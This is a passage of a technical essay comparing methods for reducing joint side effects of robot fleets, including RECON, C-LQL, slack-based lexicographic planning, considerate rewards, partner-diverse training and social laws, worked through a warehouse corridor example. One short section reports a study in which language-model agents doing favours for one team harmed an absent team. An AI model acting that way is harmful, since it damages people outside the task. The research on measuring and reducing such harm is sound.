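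Sampling works when the penalty has no such structure. The program draws some of the robots' possible arrival orders at random and averages over those instead of using every order. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that this takes T × n evaluations for T orders of n items, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves a bound that we can apply to the warehouse. If no robot can add more than 10 to the penalty, about 1,660 random orders are enough to bring the error for all hundred robots below 1, with 95 per cent confidence. The program then counts large shelves about 166,000 times for each joint state, which is quick for a computer.

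An error of 1 is tolerable if two robots have shares of 5 each, but not if fifty have shares of 0.2 each. Sampling more orders reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many. If the monitor's penalty function is wrong by up to some amount for every group, the error bound grows by twice that amount, and more sampling doesn't reduce this increase. A robot that never affects the penalty gets a share of exactly zero however few orders the program draws, unlike robot 3 under RECON. Newer methods do better than simple sampling. For a given error in the whole set of shares, the method in *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) needs a number of evaluations that grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

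The table's other objection is that the Shapley value can't be based on hypothetical changes specific to the side effect, but this seems to depend on how the value is defined. Rustagi and Saisubramanian give difference rewards a dash instead of a cross on this point because difference rewards can be adapted. In their experiments, they adapted them by changing only the dynamic global features. The Shapley value can be adapted in the same way. Let v(S) be the penalty when the robots in S keep their real shelves and all the others carry small ones. The shares in the example are again 5, 5 and 0.

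The table also lists an older rule, the Wonderful Life Utility, as unable to handle large or mixed groups. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes its main form as the change in the group's result if an agent "had never existed". This is essentially a difference reward and takes one extra evaluation per agent, so it's hard to see why the table lists difference rewards as able to handle such groups but not the Wonderful Life Utility.

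Computation time remains a serious objection where each group of agents is slow to evaluate. RECON's monitor can immediately apply its penalty function to any imagined group. Without such a function, a program has to run the agents again or learn to predict what each group would have done. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains language-model agents that use tools, calls estimating every agent's credit computationally intractable and instead removes one agent at a time. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of earlier Shapley methods to the many group values they have to learn. Removing agents one at a time takes much less computation, but it has the same weakness as difference rewards in that neither of two agents gets any blame when both would have to change before the harm fell.

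## Replanning so that the task still comes first

Once a robot has a local penalty, it can compute a new policy that takes the penalty into account. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a lexicographic ordering for this, as do Choudhury and colleagues. The ordering puts the robot's task first and side effects second, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Under a strict ordering, the robot can reduce side effects only by choosing among policies that are equally good for its task. Slack lets the robot give up a limited amount of task value to reduce side effects further.

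A simpler approach would be to multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer to rank the two, with the task first, partly because they can have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. They add that weights are hard to tune and may not limit how much task performance falls. Some limit seems necessary, because if going round the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer to have the rug get slightly dirty.

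### How slack limits each action

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, showed how a single agent can plan with slack. Their method discounts future rewards: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its value, where the discount γ is a number below 1. With two objectives, planning has three steps:

1. The robot solves its own task and computes Q(s, a), the total task reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its best policy.
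2. In each state, it discards every action whose Q value is more than η below the best one.
3. Using only the remaining actions, it computes the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

The per-state allowance η depends on the slack δ:

η = (1 − γ) × δ.

A robot that gave up η at every step forever would lose a total of η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ. Wray and colleagues use this worst case to prove that the robot loses at most δ in total, whichever of the remaining actions it chooses.

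Suppose the discount is 0.95 and the slack is 20, so the allowance is (1 − 0.95) × 20 = 1. Robot 1 is at the entrance to the corridor with a large shelf. Going ahead is worth 100 in expected task reward, waiting is worth 99.2 because the robot can charge its battery meanwhile, and a detour is worth 98.5. Waiting stays available because it is 0.8 below the best action, which is within the allowance, but the robot discards the detour, which is 1.5 below. In the third step, the robot chooses whichever of the two remaining actions has the lower expected penalty.

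The extra planning stage doesn't take very long. When Wray and colleagues planned routes on road maps of ten American cities, the lexicographic method took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum.

### Where the per-state rule falls short

The second step ignores how much harm an action would prevent. Robot 1 would wait, at a cost of 0.8, to lower its expected penalty by 0.01, but it would not take the detour, at a cost of 1.5, to lower it by 10.

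The rule also excludes policies that stay well within the slack. If robot 1 reached the corridor every ten steps and took the detour each time, its total loss would be 1.5 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 3.7, far below the slack of 20. The rule would allow the detour only if the operator raised the slack to 30.

Because of this, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein write in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, the rule can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their exact method limits the total loss instead of the loss at each step, and the best policy may have to choose actions randomly. In their example, one route causes a harm of 1, while another causes none but loses 1 unit of task value. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the harmless route 30 per cent of the time, so the expected harm is 0.7. A policy without randomness would have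 to take the harmful route every time.

The exact method can handle some large problems with one agent. Miura and colleagues tested it on 30 simulated search-and-rescue problems that averaged more than 88 million states. Ordinary linear programming solved none of them within an hour, but a search that explores only the promising states solved as many as 28. The per-state rule and the exact method gave similar results on one simulated racetrack, but on a rescue problem the per-state rule's results jumped suddenly as the allowance changed.

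Staying within the slack doesn't guarantee that the shelf ever arrives, because Robot 1 could keep waiting. If each wait costs 0.8, waiting for ever has a discounted cost of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, which is still within the slack of 20. Waiting also keeps the penalty at zero, so a robot that minimises its penalty might never enter the corridor. Miura and colleagues avoid this by adding up costs without a discount and assuming that never reaching the goal has infinite cost. A finite limit on the total loss then rules out endless waiting.

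### Zero slack and the choice of a larger one

With zero slack, the allowance is also zero and robot 1 can only go ahead, so the penalty has no effect on its policy, however large the penalty is. Zero slack reduces harm only where several actions are equally good for the task, for example if the detour is exactly as fast as the corridor.

In their simulations, Rustagi and Saisubramanian found that some harm could remain even after every robot had replanned. They attribute this to the priority on completing the tasks optimally, which may be impossible without side effects. This suggests that they planned with little or no slack. They call the remaining harm a characteristic of the problem rather than a limitation of RECON, their blame method. That seems fair, although an operator willing to accept slower deliveries can change the problem by allowing some slack.

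Choosing the amount of slack is harder for a group than for one robot. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a way to find the best slack for a single agent. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this method is optimal only for side effects that the agent can avoid completely while still reaching its goal. It is hard to identify these side effects in a group. If robot 1 has no other route, it can't avoid blocking the corridor, but the harm disappears if robot 2 takes a detour. The operator also has to decide how much slack each robot gets, and the robot with the most may end up doing most of the avoiding.

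### The cost of planning for all the robots at once

Suppose all three robots reach the corridor at the same time, each carrying a large shelf, and each can go through or take a detour that costs 1.5. The joint penalty is 0 for one large shelf in the corridor, 10 for two and 15 for three. Assume the slack is large enough to allow the detour.

| What the robots do | Expected joint penalty | Expected total task loss |
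|---|---|---|
| All go through | 15 | 0 |
| Each takes the detour with probability 2/3, independently | 2.8 | 3 |
| Two take the detour and one goes through | 0 | 3 |
| All take the detour | 0 | 4.5 |

The best joint choice is for exactly two robots to take the detour. Robots that choose at random without coordinating can have the same average task loss, but they block the corridor about a quarter of the time.

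With three robots and two choices each, a planner has only eight combinations to check. Full policies are much harder to plan because they specify an action for every state. In one of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations, underwater robots carry two types of chemical sample across a 20 × 20 grid. Each robot can be in any of 400 locations, carrying either type or nothing, and finished or not, which makes 2,400 states. Two robots have 5.76 million joint states, and 25 have about 10⁸⁴.

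A full joint plan would also be difficult to follow. Robot 1's action might depend on the positions of all the other robots, so the robot would need to know those positions at every step. RECON and coordinated lexicographic Q-learning (C-LQL), which is Choudhury and colleagues' method, both avoid solving the whole joint problem.

### Replanning one robot at a time

In RECON, the robots with the most blame replan separately, while the others keep their naive policies. Each replanning robot follows the three steps above, with its local penalties as the second objective.

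This approach needs a central monitor with a model of the harm, but it doesn't require a map of which robots interact or any communication between robots. After replanning, each robot can act using only its own state. Planning work grows in proportion to the number of robots that replan.

As written, the algorithm computes blame in every joint state, which would be impossible for 25 underwater robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran it with 100, so their program must have covered far fewer joint states, presumably those that occur under the naive policies.

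The number of robots that replan affects the result. In the three-robot example, all three robots have the same blame. If one replans and takes the detour, the other two still block the corridor. If two replan, the outcome is the best in the table. If all three replan, the third gives up 1.5 without reducing the harm further. An operator who doesn't know the right number could have one more robot replan at a time until the harm stops falling, but would have to measure the joint penalty each time.

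A robot that replans alone can't adjust to the other robots' current positions, so it may detour around an empty corridor. Waiting also helps little, because the robot can't tell when the other shelf has gone.

### Choosing actions together

C-LQL lets neighbouring agents take each other's current states into account. It relies on a known interaction graph, which shows which agents interact, and on a separate penalty for each linked group.

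Each agent learns the value of its own task by Q-learning. It tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually corrects its estimate of each Q value, without needing a model of its surroundings. The agents in each group also choose a delegate, which keeps a table of Q values for the group's side effects. After each step, the delegate updates the entry for the group's state s and joint action a:

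Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a*)].

Here r is the penalty the group just incurred, s′ is its next state, a* is its part of the best joint action in that state, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

When choosing an action, each agent first discards those that would worsen its task performance by more than the per-state allowance. The agents then look for the combination of remaining actions with the lowest total penalty across all the groups. This is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which several agents choose values for their own variables to optimise a shared sum. Choudhury and colleagues solve it with Max-Sum, an algorithm in which neighbours exchange messages about how good each choice would be for the rest of the network.

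Suppose robots 1 and 2 are at the corridor with large shelves, and robot 1 can't wait because its allowance is too small. Robot 1 sends robot 2 a penalty of 10 for going ahead and 0 for waiting. Robot 2 adds any penalties from its other neighbours and picks the action with the lower total. If those neighbours send no penalty for waiting, robot 2 lets robot 1 through and can follow a moment later.

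If both robots can wait, three of the four combinations have a penalty of zero: only robot 1 waits, only robot 2 waits, or both wait. The robots have to settle on the same combination, otherwise each might go ahead believing the other is waiting. Minimising the penalty alone does not favour one robot waiting over both waiting, even though the second wait is wasted. The operator could add a final step that chooses whichever of these three combinations has the smallest task loss.

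| | RECON | C-LQL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the penalty | Central monitor with a model of the harm | Simulator that gives or imitates human feedback |
| Map of which agents interact | Not needed | Needed from the start |
| Communication between agents at work | None | Messages at every step |
| Knowledge of others' states at work | None | Neighbours' states |
| Knowledge of others' task models | Held centrally, if at all | Not needed |

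Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject C-LQL as unscalable because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. In a poster about RECON, they also describe communication as not feasible. The first objection is correct in general, but it depends on the interaction graph. If 25 robots with four actions each form a chain, Max-Sum compares 16 pairs of actions on each of 24 links, or 384 pairs for one pass along the chain. Checking every joint action would mean comparing about 10¹⁵ joint actions. Max-Sum also finds the best joint action when the graph has no loops, as in a chain.

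The corridor is a much harder case. If any two of the 25 robots can meet there, the graph has 300 links and many loops, so Max-Sum may never converge or may converge on a poor combination. Larger groups also need larger tables. Two box-pushing robots with 50 states and four actions each need a table of 40,000 entries, while three need 8 million.

### How RECON performed

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in five layouts of each of their underwater, kitchen and warehouse simulations. In the kitchen, a fifth of the robots cleaned while the rest cooked.

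In simulations with 25 robots, the researchers let between 10 and 100 per cent replan, starting with those assigned the most blame. RECON reduced the side effects even when a large share of the robots kept their original policies. In larger and smaller groups, with half the robots replanning, RECON and its generalised versions reduced the penalty more than difference rewards or considerate rewards, a method that makes each robot take some account of the others. The researchers call replanning every robot practically infeasible in large systems, although the robots plan separately and could presumably do so in parallel.

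For 100 robots, RECON took 4.0 minutes in the underwater setting, 205.1 minutes in the kitchen and 12.4 minutes in the warehouse. That was 18 to 38 per cent slower than difference rewards, which took 2.9, 174.4 and 10.0 minutes. The most elaborate version, which learns to predict penalties from hypothetical as well as observed states, took 5.7, 288 and 19.0 minutes. Run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. A few hours is acceptable for an overnight update, but too slow if the other robots change their routes every hour.

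The comparison with RECON may be unfair to difference rewards. RECON compares the current penalty with the lowest one a robot could have brought about, but the formula for the difference-reward baseline uses the highest. A robot that carries a harmful sample near coral, when it could have carried a worse one, therefore gets a negative score, as though it had helped, even though carrying nothing would have been better. The formula could be a misprint, but if the simulations used it, the baseline was a weak version of difference rewards.

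The only test outside simulation used two physical robots, which made deliveries on a small indoor course. Marked spots on the course represented places where a side effect occurs, and the layout made some side effects unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Naive policies | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference rewards | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate rewards | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
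| RECON, generalised with hypothetical states | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

RECON reduced the share by about three quarters. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and the fall of 30 percentage points is more than five times the standard deviation for either RECON or the naive policies. The difference between the naive policies and difference rewards is too small to mean much. Considerate rewards did worse than the naive policies. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the small number of robots, which lowered the joint penalties and so made each robot less cautious.

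However, this course didn't isolate joint harm. As Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain on their project page, a penalty occurred when "either or both robots" carried a box over a marked spot, so one robot could cause a side effect by itself and could reduce the harm just by learning to avoid the spots. The test shows that the method works on real robots, but provides little evidence about whether it can deal with harm that requires two of them.

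### How C-LQL performed

Choudhury and colleagues tested C-LQL only in their box-pushing and painting simulations. They compared it with two methods in which each agent learns its side-effect values separately. In independent lexicographic Q-learning (I-LQL), each agent receives its own penalty from an oracle, an idealised source the researchers assumed to exist. In the no-communication version, NoCom-LQL, each agent receives an equal share of its group's actual penalty.

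With six box-pushing robots, C-LQL removed about 60 per cent of the side effects and NoCom-LQL about 50 per cent. Most of the reduction was therefore possible without coordination. But coordination made it cheaper, as the average share of the slack that each method used in a comparison of group sizes shows:

| Robots | C-LQL | NoCom-LQL | I-LQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06% | 6.63% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 7.25% | 7.45% | 5.23% |
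| 6 | 2.57% | 9.47% | 3.65% |
| 7 | 35.91% | 45.65% | 26.36% |

The slack in this comparison was 100 per cent of the task value, so the percentage of slack used is also the percentage of task value lost. With six robots, C-LQL used little more than a quarter as much slack as NoCom-LQL. I-LQL usually used the least slack, but it also removed the fewest side effects. This is not too surprising, since an individual penalty is the same whether a robot pushes its box alone or while its neighbour is pushing too.

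The average loss of task value can hide large differences between robots. With four robots and NoCom-LQL, one robot lost 21.64 per cent of its task value and another only 0.54 per cent, even though they had equal shares of the penalty.

C-LQL's best result was with seven robots, where it removed 90 per cent of the side effects. But the robots lost an average of 35.91 per cent of their task value, and one lost 45.34 per cent. With losses this large, it's hard to say that the task still came first. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that C-LQL doesn't use much slack, which is true of the tests with four to six robots but not of this one. The seven robots also worked on larger grids (7 × 7 squares each instead of 5 × 5), so either the grids or the extra robot could explain the difference from the six-robot result.

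In the painting simulation, five robots needed a slack of more than 40 per cent before C-LQL tended to beat NoCom-LQL, yet they gave up less than 5 per cent of their task value. The per-state rule explains at least some of this gap, because with the researchers' discount of 0.95, a slack of 40 per cent lets a robot give up only 2 per cent at any one step. An operator using this rule should measure the actual loss, because the slack can greatly overstate it in one setting and be much closer to it in another.

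### Which method the evidence favours

The results don't show which method is better, because RECON's reduction of about three quarters came from two physical robots and C-LQL's reductions of 60 and 90 per cent came from simulated ones, with different tasks and penalties. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also don't report how much task value their robots lost, so readers can't compare how much task value each method loses for a given reduction in harm.

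Saisubramanian is an author of both studies, and no independent group appears to have repeated either. The two papers also share several simplifications, such as tasks that don't interfere with one another, and their simulations are small. The C-LQL simulations had at most seven robots, each in its own area of no more than 49 squares, and interaction graphs without loops. The RECON simulations had up to 100 robots, but a real warehouse may change more in one shift than those simulations did in a whole run.

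The two methods would be fairly easy to compare directly. Researchers could run both on the same robots in the same corridor, with the same slack and joint penalty, and measure the harm and the task loss. With three robots of 50 states and four actions each, the joint problem has 125,000 states and 8 million state-action pairs. An ordinary computer can solve this exactly if the plan may use all three robots' positions, and the solution would show how much each method loses by avoiding the full problem. Researchers could then add loops to the interaction graph, which should be harder for C-LQL, and make the robots' timetables less regular, which should be harder for RECON.

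### Orderings that change with the situation

One extension, which Wray and colleagues included in their 2015 method, lets the order of objectives depend on the circumstances. In their main example, a semi-autonomous car puts minimising travel time first when its driver is alert, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts reducing the driver's effort first. Wray and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can't always reproduce such a policy. In their counterexample, the first objective needs a weight of one third in some states and two thirds in others.

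*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, describes RECON with one context for completing tasks and another for conditions that lead to side effects. For example, a warehouse operator might prioritize avoiding side effects at lunchtime, when many people use the corridor, and deliveries at night.

Combining policies from different contexts can stop a robot from reaching its goal. For example, a robot might put people first near the corridor and back away, then put the delivery first a few metres further off and approach again. It would go back and forth forever. Rustagi uses one program to find states from which the robot can't reach its goal, and another to revise the policies, starting with the context of lowest priority. The summary contains no new measurements of joint side effects. Its list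 of future work includes contexts that change over time and that robots can only partly observe.

### A penalty for language-model agents

Two of the C-LQL researchers also worked on *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury and colleagues), which tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents. In the tasks where the obvious way to do another team a favour harms an absent team, the penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent.

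The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of requests instead of 77.5 per cent, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points. By contrast, the results suggest that feedback about which edit had caused the damage can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be to tell a robot that its shelf had blocked the corridor because another was already there, so that it could wait for that shelf to pass instead of avoiding the corridor altogether.

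## Training agents to take others into account

Replanning corrects robots that learned their tasks alone. A developer can instead change how the agents train before deployment. The developer can add other people's interests to an agent's reward, train the agents together as the group that will be deployed, or train each agent with a wide range of partners.

### Considerate rewards

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a considerate reward, which depends partly on how well others can do once the agent has finished. The reward is for one learning agent that shares a space with others, like a student in a shared kitchen. The others follow fixed policies instead of learning, and they act only after the learner's task has ended.

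When the learner takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, it receives

α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′),

where r₁ is its own task reward. On the step that ends its task, it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Each value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect when starting from the state the learner leaves behind. The learner may not know who comes next or what they want, so P(V) assigns a probability to each possible V, and the sum averages over them. The discount is γ. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the learner's own reward and the others' expected reward, respectively, so a learner with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else.

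The designer can replace the average with the lowest possible V to guard against the worst case. Another version does not reward the agent for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so the agent has a reason to avoid harm but not to help.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average version, with both coefficients at 1, on four cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. They compared it with an ordinary reward and with an older approach in which the learner assumes it will do the next task itself. Each cell lists the number of extra steps the learner took, then the number the next agent needed.

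| Task | Ordinary reward | Learner assumes it comes next | Considerate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the considerate learner closed the fridge to keep the food from spoiling. In the peanut task, the next agent had an allergy that the learner didn't, so the considerate learner disinfected the kitchen, which takes two steps. A learner that imagined only itself coming next just wiped the kitchen down, which takes one. In the salt task, a tall learner that thought only of itself might leave the salt on a shelf that was hard for the next agent to reach.

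An agent can be too considerate. In another simulation, two agents needed the same key to make a box. A small α₂ was enough to make the first agent return the key, and it lost little by doing so. With a large α₂, it also carried materials for the second agent, and lost more by doing this than the second agent gained.

The corridor robots would learn nothing from this version, because the extra reward depends on the state at the end of the task, and by then a robot's shelf is out of the corridor whichever route it took.

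### Consideration when everyone acts at once

An earlier version of the paper, which Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues released in 2021, also covers agents that act at the same time. At every step, the learner receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the reward it believes the others just received. The others still follow fixed policies.

The researchers tried this with two agents and one key. When the first agent was inconsiderate, it left with the key, and the agents' total rewards were −24 and −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90, and the combined reward rose from −147 to −58. With α₂ above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which swapped the amounts they lost by waiting and left the combined reward at −58.

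This version could teach the corridor robots to take detours with large shelves. Suppose robot 1 trains in a simulator with robots 2 and 3, each of which has a large shelf in the corridor a tenth of the time, and with a person whose reward falls by the joint penalty. Taking a large shelf through the corridor lowers the person's reward by 1.85 on average, as calculated earlier, while a detour lowers robot 1's reward by 1.5. Robot 1 therefore takes the detour if its caring coefficient for the person is above about 0.81. Caring about robots 2 and 3 would make no difference, because their rewards don't depend on what robot 1 does. The simulator still has to include them, because one shelf alone never blocks the person's way.

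The method can also fail if all three robots learn at once, because they may all leave the corridor and then all return, as they could with repeated runs of RECON. If they learn one at a time, with a caring coefficient of 1, their choices stabilize. Once robot 1 takes the detour, robot 2 has only robot 3 to consider, so the expected harm of using the corridor is 1, which is less than the reward it would lose by taking the detour. Robots 2 and 3 both stay in the corridor. But someone has to set the order in which the robots learn, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues present considerate rewards as a method that doesn't require agreement among agents.

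Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted considerate rewards for several robots acting at once. Their formula replaces the others' expected success with the joint penalty minus the robot's own blame. In the example where robot 1's share of a penalty of 10 was 3.85, robot 1 would take account of only the other 6.15. This is quite far from the original idea, so the adapted method's poor result with two physical robots is only weak evidence against considerate rewards in general. The adapted method was the fastest in the simulations with 100 robots, taking 9.1 minutes in the warehouse, because each robot treats the others as part of its surroundings.

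### Harm to coral or a quiet room

A considerate reward reflects harm only if the harm changes someone's expected reward. Coral has no task and no policy, so it has no value function in the usual sense. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* mentions natural processes such as waterways among the things an agent should consider, but the 2022 version defines side effects as harm to other agents.

The formula would still work if a designer wrote a value function for the coral, such as one that rises with the area still alive. But the designer would first have to know that chemical residue from several robots damages coral, and anyone who knows that could write the joint penalty directly. Similarly, noise in a quiet room matters because somebody may want to use the room, but if the simulator includes no such person, nobody's reward falls when two robots push boxes next door.

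Even where the harm falls on people, the learner needs a fairly accurate estimate of what those people want. In most of the kitchen and key experiments, it had exact information about this. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate what people want by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but warn that a wrong estimate could make the agent behave harmfully.

### Training the future group together

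In joint training, agents learn alongside those they will work with, which gives them experience of one another that solo training lacks. But that experience alone won't change the corridor robots' routes if each robot's reward still covers only its own deliveries.

If the developer instead gives all three robots the same reward, their total delivery reward minus the joint penalty, they can learn that one robot goes through while the others wait. Joint training can also break the tie between identical robots, because small random differences early in training may lead one to go first, and the others can adapt.

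The resulting convention may be arbitrary. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation where two agents earn a reward only if they meet at the same one of four equally good landmarks. They trained 20 policies in five groups of four, pairing each policy with copies of itself. Most policies chose one landmark in at least 70 per cent of trials, but which landmark often varied between policies. In one group, all four policies favoured the western landmark.

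Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found something similar in Overcooked, a simulation in which two cooks make soup together. In one ring-shaped kitchen, some of their policies tended to carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same starting point.

An arbitrary convention is harmless as long as everyone follows it. Suppose one fleet has learned that the robot coming from the north enters a corridor first, and another fleet has learned that the robot from the south does. Each fleet would pass a joint test that included only its own robots. But if a robot from the first fleet comes from the north and meets one from the second fleet coming from the south, both enter and block the corridor. If their directions are swapped, both wait.

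Joint training doesn't cover a robot that the operator buys later or from another maker. The developer could retrain the whole group, or keep the existing policies fixed and train only the new robot with them. The second option takes less computation, but the new robot's maker needs working copies of the other robots' policies, which competitors may not want to share.

### Training with unfamiliar partners in mind

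Two research fields study how to build agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with its teammates without planning together beforehand. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, work on ad hoc teamwork began in 2005 as a response to the limits of agents trained as a group. In zero-shot coordination, a closely related problem, an agent has to work with independently trained partners without any further training.

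Developers usually create a population of partners with different habits and levels of skill, then train the agent to do well with all of them. To vary the level of skill, they can save copies of each partner at the start, middle and end of its training.

*PopGen* uses a language model to create the partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as a cook who focuses on putting onions in the pot, and writes a program for each. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues compared an agent trained with four of these programs to an agent trained with four partners that had each learned by playing with copies of itself. They then paired each agent with four scripted partners that neither had encountered in training.

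The agent trained with the programs earned an average team reward of 120.9, against 63.4 for the other agent. With the least compatible partner, the averages were 31.2 and 0. These results varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of about 60 for the first two averages, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The advantage was clearer in a hunting simulation, where the averages were 1.59 and 1.21, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

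The zeros occurred when the agent was paired with a partner that only served soup, because neither agent filled the pot. The agent had hardly ever needed to load onions during training, since its training partners had learned with copies of themselves and mostly loaded onions.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. In a test, 73 people each played a short game with this agent and with five others. The new agent earned the highest average team reward in both kitchens tested, and people rated it less frustrating and less likely to interfere with them.

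Neither study measured side effects. *PopGen* measured only team reward. The other study's interference ratings come closest, but they cover only a partner getting in the way of a shared task, not harm to anyone outside the game.

### What varied partners would teach the corridor robots

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) explains that ad hoc teamwork normally assumes that teammates are collaborating. The corridor robots have separate tasks, and a robot rewarded only for its own deliveries would learn the same route regardless of its partner.

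If the reward includes the joint penalty and the robot can detect other shelves, it could learn to look into the corridor and wait only if another large shelf is there. On the earlier figures, it would wait on 19 per cent of trips and lose 0.8 each time. That averages about 0.15 per trip, a tenth of what it would lose by always taking the detour. This assumes that one wait is long enough and that two robots don't arrive together.

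If two robots do arrive together, how each one acts depends on the mix of partners it trained with. Suppose some partners always give way and others never do. Waiting reduces a robot's total reward by 0.8, while going ahead when the partner doesn't give way reduces it by 10, with the penalty measured in the same units as the task reward. Going ahead is then better if fewer than 8 per cent of partners don't give way. A robot would therefore learn to go ahead if one in twenty of its training partners never gave way. In a warehouse where no other robot gives way, it would then block the corridor every time it and another robot arrived together.

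*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proposes training agents against the least favourable mix of partners instead of an assumed one. In the paper's experiments, which included simulated cooking, this was more robust than several standard methods. A corridor robot trained this way would wait, because its worst possible loss is 0.8 if it waits and 10 if it doesn't. It would also wait needlessly in a warehouse where everyone else gives way.

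Training agents with more varied partners doesn't reliably teach them to coordinate with strangers. *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained in Overcooked with the most varied population of partners the researchers could measure coordinated worse with strangers. A population helped more if an agent could learn from it how to infer what a partner was doing. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also states that partner variety often fails to produce reliable coordination with strangers.

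Tests with unfamiliar partners can also be too easy if the same procedure generated the training and test partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained with two standard methods performed worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. A developer of corridor robots would therefore benefit from testing them with another maker's robot.

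### Training now or correcting later

Computing time need not be the main difficulty in training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, which takes about 28 hours at the roughly 30,000 steps per second they report for one graphics processor. Training six partners and the final agent would take about eight days on one processor, or a little over two days if the partners trained in parallel. A real robot that made one decision per second would need 95 years for as many steps, so the training has to happen in a simulator.

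Building that simulator is probably harder. It must include the corridor, the people, other robots that behave realistically, and a penalty for blocking the way, and the developer has to know about the harm before they can simulate it. Extra training can prevent only joint side effects that somebody has foreseen or that resemble ones in the simulator.

If the operator corrects the agents after launch, nobody has to guess in advance which harms will occur. Replanning is also quick once a monitor has a model of the harm, and takes minutes for 100 simulated warehouse robots. But the harm to people in the corridor continues until somebody notices it, and the operator may have to repeat the correction whenever the fleet or the building changes.

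Whether to train robots further before launch or correct problems afterward depends partly on how many warehouses will use them. Suppose each warehouse would otherwise have one blocked corridor, which costs 2,000 dollars to correct, including the inconvenience beforehand. If the extra training costs 50,000 dollars and prevents half of these blockages, it saves an average of 1,000 dollars per warehouse and pays for itself after 50 warehouses. A manufacturer with hundreds of customers should therefore train its robots not to block corridors before launch, while an operator building robots for a single site would do better to monitor them and correct what goes wrong. The manufacturer's customers would still need monitoring for the remaining blockages and for any harm the simulator didn't include.

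## Rules and physical changes for the shared space

An operator who cannot retrain the robots or make them replan can still restrict their actions or alter the building. These measures also suit a building where several companies run robots, because each company can keep its own software.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied rules that every robot in a shared space has to obey. One of their examples was a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building at Stanford University, which members of the department would program individually. Nobody would want to reprogram the whole group whenever one robot joined or left. If the robots settled each conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A law such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on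 collisions without constant negotiation or requests to a controller.

In their model, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds. For example, a constraint could forbid entering the corridor when the robot is carrying a large shelf. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

A good law must also let the robots do their work. The designer lists the states a robot may need to move between, called focal states, such as being at the loading door or at a particular storage place. A law is useful if a robot in any focal state has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other law-abiding robots do. Forbidding all movement would keep the corridor clear, but it isn't useful because the robots couldn't deliver any shelves. Forbidding large shelves in the corridor is useful only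 if robots can take them by another route to everywhere they are needed.

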